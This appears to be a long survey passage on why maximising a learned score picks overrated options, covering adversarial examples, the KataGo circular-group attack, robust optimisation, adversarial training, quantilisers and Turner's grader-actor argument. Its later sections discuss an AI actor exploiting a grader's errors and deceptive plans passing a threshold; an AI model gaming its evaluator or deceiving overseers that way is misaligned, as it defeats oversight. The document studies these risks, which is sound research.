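The result separates two causes of shortfall that a test set cannot tell apart after the fact. The first is error on the reference distribution, such as the ten overrated candidates in the earlier example, which a large enough sample would have revealed. The second is a fragile feature, which may cause no error on that distribution and may even lower the average error. It stops predicting the true value only when a search changes the feature without changing what it normally accompanies. Training on more photographs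 of the same kind would therefore reinforce the network's use of the feature.

Fragile features do not explain every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that do not use them. His examples did not transfer to other networks, and a new network trained on them could not learn to classify ordinary images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", blind spots in one particular set of weights. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes fragile features that are artefacts of a data set from those that are small patterns which look meaningless alone but occur with recognisable ones. Data from another source might expose an artefact, but would probably still contain a pattern that really accompanies the object.

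### Starting from noise

The search is easier when the input doesn't have to stay close to a real image. In 2014 Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune used simulated evolution to produce unrecognisable images that networks classified with high confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues found that such a search was often unnecessary. They gave a digit classifier 10,000 images of random noise, and it assigned 98.35% of them to some digit with a probability above one half. Its average confidence in those answers was 92.8%.

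Getting noise classified as a particular class took slightly more work. A network trained on CIFAR-10 classified no plain noise images as aeroplanes, but it classified 24.7% of them as aeroplanes after one gradient step changed the images towards that class. Averaged over the ten classes, a single step succeeded 75.3% of the time. Linear models have a similar weakness, since multiplying every input by ten also multiplies Σ wᵢxᵢ by ten, so scores can become extreme far from the training data.

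Goodfellow and colleagues then trained a digit network to reject random noise. Its error rate on noise fell to zero, but noise with one gradient step added still fooled it. A radial basis function network made no errors on plain noise, because its scores fall towards zero away from the examples it has learned. But Goodfellow and colleagues note that its units do not generalise well, and the deeper versions that could resist adversarial changes had high error even on their training data.

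In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) studied images that researchers optimise to find out what a unit inside a network responds to. These images usually activate the unit far more strongly than any natural image does. Geirhos and colleagues compared the activity that optimised images and photographs caused in each layer of a standard photograph classifier. Through the first two-thirds of the network, an image optimised for a class caused activity about as different from that of the class's photographs as photographs of other classes did.

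Geirhos and colleagues also showed that good test results place almost no constraint on the maximising input. They added a term to the units in one layer of another classifier. The term stays at zero for natural images and becomes active only at the higher activations that optimisation reaches. All 512 units in the layer then had nearly the same maximising image, which the researchers could choose, while the classifier's accuracy on the test photographs did not change. No test on natural images could have revealed the difference. They built this network deliberately, though, and ordinary training might never produce one like it.

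### Finding the exact maximum

Gradient ascent can stop at a local peak, but an exact search is possible in principle for networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit computes a weighted sum g of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs g if it is positive and 0 otherwise. For any fixed choice of active units, the network is a linear function, and a standard algorithm can find its highest value. A mixed-integer linear programme searches every combination by adding a variable for each unit that is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if not. A solver that runs to completion returns the argmax and proves that no permitted input scores higher.

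The number of combinations can double with each added unit. Tong and colleagues gave Gurobi, a commercial solver, one hour on networks with random weights. They considered it very unlikely to finish within that hour except on the smallest, which had 10 inputs and one layer of 100 units. On the larger, deeper networks it sometimes failed to find any valid solution. Their own method does not guarantee finding the highest-scoring input. It finds the best input within one linear region, steps slightly across the boundary, and repeats until the score stops rising.

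They compared the two on a digit classifier with 97.04% test accuracy and two layers of 500 units. For each of 50 images, both methods tried to raise a wrong digit's score as far as possible above the right digit's while changing the pixels by less than 5 in total. The local search did better on 68% of the images and Gurobi on 30%. For five images, the local search found a change that fooled the classifier, but Gurobi did not find one within its hour. An unfinished search that finds no error is therefore weak evidence that none exists, even if the method would be exact given enough time.

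### KataGo and the circular group

The board game Go offers a test with a much stronger learned score. KataGo, an open-source Go program, uses a network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning from a position. It chooses each move by searching a tree of possible continuations and evaluating them with the same network. The network learns from games KataGo plays against itself, so the positions in those games form its reference distribution.

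Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The program could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights or gradients. The first version got KataGo to pass early, which ended the game. After the researchers blocked that attack, training produced another that gets KataGo to form a large circular group of stones and then captures it. For most of a typical game, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was above 99%, and it often collapsed only one move before the capture.

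The attacker loses to amateur Go players, and its training used about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's. But it won 97.3% of its games against KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 steps per move, which is enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. At ten million steps, which take over an hour per move on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72%. More search helps KataGo, but it still evaluates the end of each continuation with a network that misjudges circular groups.

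In December 2022 KataGo's developers added positions of this kind to its training, as the starting point for 0.08% of games. The original attack soon stopped working, and lost all 50 games against a May 2023 network searching only 32 steps. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games against the same network searching 4,096 steps.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested newer KataGo networks and two other defences. One was adversarial training, a form of robust optimisation, with nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to adapt. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its evaluation from small patches of the board, with a vision transformer. The table gives results for circular-group attacks, using an attacker trained or retrained against each defence.

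| Version of KataGo attacked | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 network, no defence | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 2022 network, no defence | 1,000,000 | 82% |
| 2022 network, no defence | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| May 2023, trained on circular groups | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023, trained on circular groups | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023, more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, more such training | 65,536 | 56% |
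| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

With the defences, attacks took more compute and were sometimes less reliable. A new attacker trained against the nine-round defender won 81% of games at 512 steps but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness, in which the December 2023 network needlessly gives away two stones. That attack won 91% of games at 512 steps. Training against a known attack took little compute and worked against that attack, but it did not protect against variants that people find no harder to answer. The most recent official network tested dates from May 2024, so these tests do not show whether later versions of KataGo are still vulnerable.

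Since the transformer failed too, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only against copies of itself may rarely reach the positions that would correct its evaluation of circular groups.

### An opponent and an optimiser

An attacker looks for inputs where the score and the true value differ. Szegedy and colleagues kept their changes small so that the true class would stay the same while the score moved. Wang and colleagues trained their attacker on the actual results of games, the true values that KataGo's estimates should predict. A system that maximises its own score has no such information about where its errors are. It also has no reason to choose a bad input with a score of 0.9 if it can find a good one with 0.99. KataGo's losses therefore do not measure how often a program will go wrong when it picks its highest-rated option.

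Even without an attacker, an optimiser goes wrong if an overrated input scores higher than all the good ones, as in the example of a million candidates. The unusually strong activations that Geirhos and colleagues describe suggest that unrestricted optimisation does reach inputs that score higher than every natural one. An optimiser can also move much further from the data than an attacker who must keep an image looking the same.

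A system can maximise its own score and still do well. KataGo chooses moves that its network rates highly, and against normal opponents it plays far better than people do. It has few legal moves to choose from, and it trains on games in which it chose the moves, so when it overrates a move it tends to play that move, lose, and learn from the result. For this reason, Wang and colleagues expected self-play to have removed the weaknesses that are easy to find. A network that rates protein designs gets no such correction during gradient ascent, because nobody knows a design's true value until a laboratory has made and tested it.

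## Robust optimisation and its use with learned models, 1973 to 2026

Robust optimisation is a cautious way to choose among options whose true values cannot be measured in advance. The analyst states a set of possibilities to guard against, called an uncertainty set, and picks the option whose worst case among them is best. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the method to a 1973 paper by Soyster and name the optimizer's curse as one of the problems that led to it. Few researchers took up the method until the late 1990s, when Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, El Ghaoui and others extended it and faster algorithms made the calculations practical.

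### The worst case over a set of weights

The calculation is short for a linear score, s(x) = w·x, where w·x means the sum of each input multiplied by its weight. Suppose the true value is linear too, but its weights differ from the estimate w by an unknown vector u of length at most r. The true value of x is then w·x + u·x. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, u·x is never below −r·|x|, where |x| is the length of x (the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates). It equals −r·|x| when u has length r and points the opposite way to x. Therefore

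worst-case value of x = w·x − r·|x|

Take estimated weights of (3, 1), r = 2 and two options.

| Option | Length | Estimated value | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = (3, 4) | 5 | 13 | 3 |
| B = (4, 0) | 4 | 12 | 4 |

A has the highest estimated value, but the robust choice is B. For any r below 1, the robust choice would also be A. B's higher worst case does not prove that B is better, because the two worst cases come from different weights. A's worst case is 3, when the true weights are (1.8, −0.6), and B's is 4, when they are (1, 1), but A would be worth 7 with B's worst-case weights.

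If the true weights lie in the set, the formula gives a lower limit on the true value of every option at once, so the limit also holds for whichever option a search selects. Choosing the option with the highest worst case also limits the regret to 2r·|x*|, where x* is the best option. The chosen option is worth at least its own worst case, which is at least the worst case of x*, and the worst case of x* is at most 2r·|x*| below its true value.

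Protecting against error at every input requires a large penalty when there are many weights. Suppose each of 100 estimated weights has an independent error with standard deviation σ. The estimate for an option fixed in advance is typically wrong by about σ·|x|. But the distance between the estimated and true weights is about √100 · σ = 10σ, so r has to be at least that large for the set to contain the true weights, and the formula then subtracts ten times the typical error. A search free to move in any direction could find an x that lines up with the errors, where the estimate is wrong by the full amount, but this would almost never happen in a choice among a few listed options.

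### A budget for the errors

Soyster's version allows every uncertain number to take its worst value at the same time. If each weight may be wrong by up to e, the worst-case value of x is w·x − e · Σ|xᵢ|. For an option with 100 inputs all equal to 1, this subtracts 100e.

Independent errors rarely all point the same way. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski therefore proposed subtracting Ω · e · |x|, where the analyst chooses Ω. *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis, 2010) explains that if the errors are independent and average zero, the true value falls below the result with probability at most exp(−Ω²/2). With Ω = 3, this upper bound is 1.1%, and the amount subtracted from the same option falls to 30e.

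Bertsimas and Sim (2004) reached a similar result by limiting how many weights can be wrong. The analyst sets a budget of uncertainty, Γ, and the worst case allows only the Γ most harmful weights to change. If the errors are independent and symmetric, the chance that the true value is lower than this worst case is at most exp(−Γ²/2n), where n is the number of uncertain weights. The robust version of a linear programme is still linear, so standard software can solve it. The table applies the method to the option with 100 inputs.

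| Budget Γ | Amount subtracted | Upper limit on the chance of a lower true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none |
| 10 | 10e | 61% |
| 30 | 30e | 1.1% |
| 50 | 50e | 0.0004% |
| 100 | 100e | 0 |

Raising the budget beyond 50 lowers the estimated value further and adds almost no protection. The bound guarantees very little when the budget is below 10. The budget needed for a 1% bound grows with the square root of n, so it is about 30 weights out of 100 but only about 300 out of 10,000. *Effective Budget of Uncertainty for Classes of Robust Optimization* (2019) shows that the method can still overprotect in some problems whose constraint limits are uncertain.

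These probabilities apply to an option fixed in advance. With 1,000 options, a 1.1% chance for each means that as many as 11 may be worth less than their stated worst case, and a search favours overrated options. A simple correction is to raise the budget to 48, which cuts each chance to 0.001%. Adding these up gives at most a 1% chance that any of the 1,000 falls below its worst case. The correction is small because the errors are bounded and independent, and it would not cover a few weights with errors far larger than e.

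Bertsimas and colleagues tested how much performance robust methods give up in a problem where an investor divides money between ten assets and cash. Using 300 monthly returns from 1981 onwards, they compared three robust methods with an exact calculation that minimised the probability of a loss for a given expected return. When future returns followed the historical distribution exactly, the exact portfolios reduced that probability by at most 2–3% compared with the two better robust methods. The third robust method, which used a budget of uncertainty, was often more cautious than necessary.

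Bertsimas and colleagues then changed every return at random by up to 2%. At least one robust method now beat the exact portfolio in every comparison, and the budgeted portfolios hardly changed. This was a single random trial, though they call the result typical. The robust methods produced 600 portfolios in under ten minutes, while eight exact portfolios took about 5.2 hours.

### Worst cases over distributions

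An uncertainty set can also contain probability distributions. Training normally minimises the average loss over the training examples, where the loss is a measure of error such as the squared difference between score and true value. Distributionally robust optimisation instead minimises the largest average loss over a set of distributions near the training distribution. Kuhn and colleagues credit the idea to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should buy when only the mean and variance of demand are known.

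One way to define "near" is to limit the chi-squared divergence, which depends on the same quantity as the coverage coefficient C. Let q be the training distribution, p another distribution, z(x) the loss on x, and m the average loss under q. Then

average loss under p = m + Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x) − 1] · (z(x) − m)

The mean square of the term in square brackets is C − 1, and the mean square of z(x) − m is the variance of the loss. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to their product gives

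worst average loss = m + √(C − 1) · (standard deviation of the loss)

where C is the largest coverage coefficient that the set allows. Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, prove that this is exact if the density ratio can rise in a straight line with the loss without any example needing a negative probability. Otherwise the right-hand side is an upper limit.

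Suppose one model has a loss of 1 on 10% of examples and 0 on the rest, and another has a loss of 0.12 on every example. The uneven model has the lower average, 0.10. Its standard deviation is 0.3, so with C = 1.25 its worst average loss is 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.25, which occurs when the bad examples make up 25% of the total. The even model's worst average is still 0.12, so the robust method selects it. In Duchi and Namkoong's classification experiments, robust training improved results on rare classes and slightly worsened them on common ones.

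Their set is meant to cover sampling error, so it shrinks as the data grow. They set C to 1 + 2ρ/N, where N is the number of training examples and ρ controls the confidence level. With 10,000 examples and ρ = 5, C is 1.001, and the multiplier on the standard deviation is 0.03. For best-of-n, C is about n/2 if no scores tie. With n = 1,000, C is therefore about 500 and the multiplier is 22. Robust training at the usual setting therefore offers almost no protection against even a moderate search.

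In the example of a million candidates, a larger set would help if the training data included all of them. With C = 500, the worst distribution makes the ten overrated candidates about 7,000 times likelier, which raises their share to 7% and the mean squared error from 0.00004 to 0.28, so training would concentrate on correcting them. But a sample of 10,000 candidates probably contains none of the ten, and a chi-squared set built around a sample gives zero probability to any input missing from it, however large the set is. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) points out this limitation, which also applies to sets based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, another common measure of how much two distributions differ.

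A set of distributions based on Wasserstein distance does include some that give probability to new inputs. This distance is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into another. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) shows that such a set, if large enough, can contain the true distribution with high probability, even when that distribution is continuous and the sample is finite. But someone has to supply the loss at the new inputs, because it hasn't been measured there. If the new input is a slightly changed image, one can reasonably assume that the correct label stays the same.

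### Training against the worst input

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used that assumption to write adversarial training as a robust optimisation problem:

minimise over the weights: average over examples of [ max over permitted changes d of loss(x + d, label of x) ]

The permitted changes form a box, in which each pixel may move by at most a fixed amount. The algorithm finds an approximate maximum by projected gradient descent (PGD), then adjusts the weights:

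1. Start from a random point in the box around a training image.
2. Move each pixel by a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and bring any pixel that leaves the box back to its edge. Repeat this several times.
3. Adjust the network's weights to reduce the loss on the altered image, then go on to other images.

The last step relies on Danskin's theorem, which implies that the gradient of a maximum can be computed at the input that attains it. The theorem's conditions don't strictly hold for these networks, and projected gradient descent (PGD) finds only an approximate maximum, but in the experiments the loss on altered images fell steadily.

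If PGD missed the worst changes to an image, training against it would give false confidence. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different altered images, but their losses were similar, with no extreme outliers. This is good evidence that other gradient methods would not find much higher losses, although an isolated peak could still exist.

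Networks trained on large changes made by a weaker search, the single-step fast gradient sign method, adapted to those particular changes and had no resistance to PGD. Network size also mattered, as some small networks that could learn to classify ordinary images gave every image the same class when trained against PGD.

For handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues allowed brightness changes of up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. For CIFAR-10, they allowed changes of up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, and the attack took seven steps per image in training and 20 in the hardest test. The table combines their results with later ones from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that retests published networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. CIFAR-100 is a similar data set with 100 classes.

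| Data set and network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, adversarial training, 2017 | 98.8% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training, as first reported in 2017 | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training of 2017, retested | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, leading network in April 2026 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
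| CIFAR-100, leading network in April 2026 | 75.22% | 42.66% |

The 2017 result for CIFAR-10 fell by less than two points when retested, so the original attack was a fairly good test. The leading CIFAR-10 network dates from 2024 and was trained on an extra 300 million synthetic images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists it first. Progress since 2017 has been substantial, but the leading network still misclassifies more than a quarter of test images under changes that people barely notice.

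Making a network robust also lowers its accuracy on ordinary inputs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared robust networks with ordinarily trained ones of the same architecture. The robust ones were on average 7.9 percentage points less accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, 14.0 points on CIFAR-100, and 8.5 points on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Many of the robust networks trained on extra data, so these figures may understate the loss of accuracy. One likely reason for the loss is that a network that stops using fragile features is harder to fool but has less information about ordinary images.

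### Attacks and proofs

Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, explain that accuracy under attack is an upper limit on true robust accuracy, the share of images that the network classifies correctly under every permitted change. The limit can fall whenever someone finds a better attack. RobustBench records several such falls, including one defence's from 71.28% to 64.20% and another's from 18.50% to 7.40%. Bunzel names a network with 75.28% as the most robust on CIFAR-10, but RobustBench has cut that figure to 73.10% after a stronger attack.

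Certification proves, for particular images, that no permitted change alters the answer, which gives a lower limit on accuracy under such changes. One simple method carries ranges through the network. As with a linear score, changing each input by up to e can change a weighted sum by up to e · Σ|wᵢ|. The range of each unit's output then becomes an input range for the next layer. The proof is complete if the right class's lowest possible score is higher than the highest possible score of every other class.

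These ranges are usually too wide. Suppose two units both output max(0, x) for the same x between −1 and 1, and the next unit subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0. But the method uses only the range of each output, 0 to 1, so it gives a range of −1 to 1 for the result. Such errors can build up from layer to layer, so the method may fail to prove that a robust network is robust. Exact search avoids this problem, but it is often too slow, as Tong and colleagues found.

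Making a network's robustness provable can lower its accuracy on unaltered images. According to RobustBench, a five-layer network from 2020 had a provable accuracy of 32.24% on CIFAR-10 with changes of 8 levels, and an accuracy of 32.64% under AutoAttack, so the proof was nearly as strong as it could be. But the network classified only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly, which is about the accuracy the 2017 adversarially trained network achieved under attack. Certification methods may have improved since 2020, but Mu and Lim still say that formal verification takes too much computation for large networks, and that a substantial gap often remains between what attacks and proofs can establish.

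### Searches that leave the set

All of these guarantees hold only inside the uncertainty set. Mądry and colleagues tested their digit network with larger changes than it was trained on, and its accuracy dropped sharply soon after the permitted change passed 0.3. There is also a limit to how far the box can be enlarged. They point out that an attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey, so no classifier can recover the label. A search that starts from random noise, or changes an image without restriction, is outside any box for which the training makes sense.

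In design problems, adversarial training relies on a doubtful assumption even within the range of changes it covers. It assigns the original label to every altered input, assuming that the true value is the same, but someone who wants a better protein is looking for changes that alter the true value. If the score stayed constant around each known protein, it could not identify the improvements nearby.

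An analyst could instead define a set of functions that covers every possible input. Suppose a laboratory has measured the true values of some proteins exactly, and the analyst assumes that one mutation changes the value by at most L. The set contains every function that matches the measurements and obeys this limit. A design three mutations away from a protein worth 7 is then worth at least 7 − 3L. With several measured proteins, each gives such a lower limit, and the worst-case value of the design is the highest of them:

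worst-case value of a design = max over measured proteins of (measured value − L × number of mutations from it)

A protein's guaranteed value can never exceed the highest measured value, so the robust choice is always a protein the laboratory has already tested. An untested design might be much better, but its guaranteed value is lower.

A new design can win only if the analyst assumes more about how values change away from the data. Any lower confidence bound in reinforcement learning also requires such assumptions. The linear example assumed that the true value is linear everywhere. Option B, (4, 0), had a worst-case value of 4, and an option ten times as long in the same direction has a worst-case value of 40. The formula therefore gives higher values to options farther in that direction, although measurements near the known options cannot show whether the true value remains linear that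 far out.

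## Limiting the search instead of correcting the score, 2015 to 2022

Shrinkage and robust optimisation replace the learned score with a more cautious one, and the system then picks the input that maximises the new score. Another proposal leaves the learned score unchanged and stops the system from maximising it.

### Accepting anything good enough

The economist Herbert Simon introduced the word "satisficing", from "satisfy" and "suffice", in 1956. He used it to describe how people decide when finding the best option would take too much calculation or information. They set a threshold, examine options in turn and take the first one that reaches it. If none does, they lower the threshold.

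A threshold does not exclude overrated options, because their scores are high enough to pass it. In the earlier example of a million candidates, about 100,000 good ones and the ten worthless ones that score 2 pass a threshold of 0.9. A system that examines candidates in random order and takes the first one that passes will accept a worthless one about once in 10,000 searches. At a threshold of 0.99999, only about ten good candidates pass, and the chance of accepting a worthless one rises to a half. If the system generates its candidates by gradient ascent instead, the threshold does not limit that chance, because the first candidate to pass may well be overrated.

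The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015), which announced work by its researcher Jessica Taylor, mentions the further objection that a capable system might reach its threshold by building a maximiser and giving it the task.

### Drawing at random from the top fraction

Taylor's proposal, the quantiliser, specifies how to pick among the acceptable options. It needs a fraction q and a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. The base distribution serves as the reference distribution here. The quantiliser then follows three steps:

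1. Rank the options by learned score.
2. Go down the ranking until the options included have a total base probability of q.
3. Draw one of them at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, gives the exact rule for an option that straddles the boundary. Every option above it gets its base probability divided by q, and the boundary option gets whatever probability remains. With q = 0.25, five options might come out like this:

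| Learned score | Base probability | Quantiliser's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0 |

With q = 1, the quantiliser copies the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it picks the highest-scoring option that the base distribution can produce.

Write b(x) for the base probability of x and p(x) for the quantiliser's. Then p(x) ≤ b(x)/q for every option, so the density ratio never exceeds 1/q. This is clear for the options above and below the boundary. At the boundary, the included options have a total base probability of at least q, so dividing all of them by q would give a total of at least 1. The remainder left for the boundary option therefore cannot exceed its own b(x)/q. Now let c(x) be any cost that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(x) and summing gives

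Σ p(x) · c(x) ≤ (1/q) · Σ b(x) · c(x)

The quantiliser's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, even if the cost is unknown. Suppose the base distribution is human behaviour, and people cause a disaster once in a million actions. If each disaster has a cost of 1, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 causes one at most once in 10,000 actions. It reaches that limit only if every disastrous action ranks in the top 1%.

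The absolute error of the score is never negative, so the expected shortfall is at most the mean absolute error divided by q. The ten overrated candidates give a mean absolute error of 0.00002. With q = 0.01, the limit is 0.002, and the expected shortfall equals this limit because all ten candidates are in the top 1%.

| q | Chance of a worthless candidate | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 0.50 |
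| 0.1 | 0.01% | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 0.1% | 0.994 |
| 0.001 | 1% | 0.99 |
| 0.0001 | 10% | 0.90 |
| 0.00001 | 100% | 0 |

According to *Explained simply quantilizers*, an introduction for general readers, quantilisers choose from many mild actions and very few extreme ones. Whether this is true depends on q, and in the last row the top fraction contains only errors. The best value of q is about 0.0045, but finding it requires knowing roughly how common the errors are.

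MIRI reports that quantilising is optimal among strategies with the same limit on harm. If no option's probability may rise by more than a factor of 1/q, a strategy gets the highest expected score by giving the top-ranked option as much probability as the limit allows, then the next, until the probability runs out, which is what a quantiliser does. A strategy that raises even one option's probability beyond that limit loses the guarantee, because all the harm might come from that option.

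### What the bound leaves open

The guarantee assumes that the score leaves out only harms. Carey splits true value into the score and a hidden part, and supposes that the hidden part averages at least −k under the base distribution. If it is never positive, the quantiliser loses at most k/q. If it can be as high as c, then c minus the hidden part is a cost that is never negative, and applying the bound to it gives

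expected hidden part ≥ −k/q − c(1 − q)/q

With k = 0, c = 1 and q = 0.01, this limit is −99. The average under the base distribution can be zero because common benefits balance large harms, and the quantiliser may select the harms without the benefits. Carey also proves that if the hidden part has a lower limit but no upper one, one of two options, copying the base distribution or maximising the score, has a better guarantee than any quantiliser in between. If the hidden part has no limit in either direction, only copying has a guarantee.

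The base distribution must also be safe. To be 95% confident that its disaster rate is below one in a million, someone would have to observe about three million actions without a disaster. In practice the base would probably be a learned model of human behaviour, so the bound would depend on the model's disaster rate, which may be higher than people's. A very accurate model may predict one action with near certainty, which leaves the quantiliser almost nothing to choose from. If the model is less certain, some of the variety in its predictions comes from gaps in what it has learned. In a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, a contributor to a proposal for risk-averse AI called training a quantiliser an open problem.

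Risk accumulates over repeated choices. A quantiliser that causes one disaster in 10,000 choices has a 63% chance of causing at least one over 10,000 independent choices, compared with 1% for the base distribution. Quantilising each step separately raises the risk further when a disaster requires several steps. If it requires three particular actions in a row, and people take each one 1% of the time, independently of the others, they cause the disaster once in a million attempts. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 takes all three actions with certainty if each ranks first at its step. Quantilising once over complete three-step plans would restore the limit of one in 10,000. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to tasks in which each action affects later situations, and gives a polynomial-time algorithm. It generalises quantilising in repeated games under an assumption that costs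 are independent, which probably excludes disasters of this kind.

The same limit also caps how much a quantiliser can achieve. If a good result takes ten steps and people get each one right half the time, they succeed once in 1,024 attempts. Quantilising over whole attempts with q = 0.01 raises the success rate to at most 9.8%. A plan that nobody would ever try has a base probability of zero, so the quantiliser never selects it.

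Carey tested quantilisers, which were networks trained to imitate the highest-scoring human demonstrations, on three simulated tasks with deliberately poor scores. In Mountain Car, the score rewarded being far to the right, although the aim was to finish quickly. In Hopper, it rewarded a one-legged robot for leaning forward, although the aim was to keep moving. In Video Pinball, the score was the ordinary game score, but the true value subtracted a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers.

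In all three tasks, a reinforcement learner that maximised the score did badly on true value, and the quantilisers did better. Only the Hopper quantiliser with q = 0.01, which used about 38 of 3,835 demonstrations, clearly improved on imitating all the demonstrations. On the other two tasks, the quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation, despite the claim in the paper's abstract that they outperformed the baselines. Taylor's guarantee applied only to Video Pinball. These networks only approximate a quantiliser, so the results are a weak test of the theory, but the results suggest that a practical version can lose a quantiliser's small advantage over imitation.

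### Agents that maximise an evaluation

In 2022, the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner made a more general case against maximising. He considered a system in which one part, the actor, proposes plans and another, the grader, predicts how many diamonds each plan will produce. If the actor's only goal is a high grade, it will choose a plan that makes the grader predict a billion diamonds over one that would actually produce a million. The actor is therefore searching for the grader's errors, even if the system's designers wanted diamonds.

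Turner illustrates this with two children. One wants to do whatever his mother would rate as working hard, and the other wants to work hard. They behave alike at first, but as the first child gets cleverer, he discovers things that raise her rating and have nothing to do with work. Turner accepts some uses of an evaluation, because someone who thinks of five ways to spend an afternoon and picks the one that sounds most fun is still aiming at fun.

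Turner's argument relies on the number of possible plans. With ten actions to choose from at each of 30 steps, there are 10^30 plans, and a grader would have to avoid overrating any of them too much. Turner thinks this is about as hard for diamonds as for human values, so a simpler goal would not help much. He also doubts that Smith and Winkler's shrinkage would help, because such a wide search would also find the mistakes in the prior.

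Turner also considered satisficing. Suppose a plan has 30 steps with ten options each. To pass the threshold, an honest plan has to fix 20 of the steps, while a plan that deceives the grader has to fix only 15. The remaining steps can be anything, so there are 10^10 versions of the honest plan and 10^15 of the deceptive one. A random choice among acceptable plans would be 100,000 times likelier to deceive. This calculation assumes that every plan is equally likely, and a base distribution drawn from human behaviour could favour honest plans. Turner objects to quantilisers because nobody has said what the base distribution and q should be.

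Turner's argument shows that the actor has no reason to avoid the grader's errors, but an error misleads the actor only if the grader rates a bad plan above every good one. One objection is therefore that the grader only needs to be accurate enough that the actor cannot exploit its remaining errors. The accuracy required depends on the strength of the search.

### Values that shape the search

Turner instead proposes an agent whose values influence which plans it thinks of. A person planning a trip to the shops considers perhaps two or three plans, and most of the effort goes into coming up with them. He describes a value as many small influences on decisions, each active in certain situations. Someone who likes sweets would still like them after losing a few of these influences, so no single influence has to be right for every imaginable plan.

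He sketched such a planner in code, which he said left a lot out. It starts with a plan to do nothing and samples five changes from a model of plausible changes. It adopts the first that raises the predicted number of diamonds, and repeats until it finds no improvement. This is still a search against a learned score, and it gets stronger quickly with each round. Picking one of five samples can make a particular change up to five times more likely, so ten rounds can make a particular sequence of changes almost ten million times more likely.

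Some of Turner's critics argued that drawing from plausible plans is itself a kind of maximising. Choose the distribution p that maximises

β · Σ p(x) · s(x) − Σ p(x) · log[p(x)/b(x)]

where the second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the base distribution. The solution makes p(x) proportional to b(x) · exp(β · s(x)), the formula Dandapanthula and colleagues use for training. But this is a maximum over distributions, and a draw from the best distribution can differ greatly from the best single option. A language model asked to praise a company will usually write a reasonable essay. A search for the single most probable 600-word text might return the word "good" 600 times. The difference shrinks as β rises, because more of the probability moves to the highest-scoring options.

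### Evaluating the method of search

Another reply is that exhaustive search is dangerous, but a sensible agent would avoid it. An agent that maximises over plans predicts what would happen if it carried out each one, and it could also predict what would happen if it chose plans by a given method. It would then predict that searching every plan tends to return one it has overrated, and choose another method. Turner agrees, and expects capable agents to avoid the worst of the optimizer's curse because it interferes with their goals.

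The second evaluation would normally also be a learned score, with search methods as its inputs. If it rates each method by the score of the plan that method returns, it will always rate the wider search higher. In the million-candidate example, it would rate a full search at 2 and a search of 1,000 candidates at about 1, although their true values are 0 and 0.99. The second evaluation therefore needs separate information, such as a record of how plans chosen by each method turned out.

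Such a record makes the reply much more convincing, because there are usually few methods to compare. With five equally good methods and independent normal errors, the highest estimate is too high by only 1.16 standard deviations on average. But a record of weak searches can mislead an agent about strong ones. In the same example, the average true value is 0.909 when the agent searches 10 candidates, 0.989 with 100 and 0.994 with 300. A score fitted to these averages would probably be higher for larger searches, yet the average true value falls to 0.37 with 100,000 candidates. Of the searches with 300 candidates, 0.3% return something worthless, which could serve as a warning, but an agent with only 100 such searches to learn from has a 74% chance of never having seen this happen.

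An agent could also learn about the danger from a general argument, such as an explanation of the optimizer's curse, rather than from experience. That may be enough for it to reject exhaustive search, but not to determine when a smaller search becomes unsafe. If it searches a very large number of possible methods for the one with the highest rating, it faces the same problem with methods that it had with plans.

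### Whether values are easier to get right

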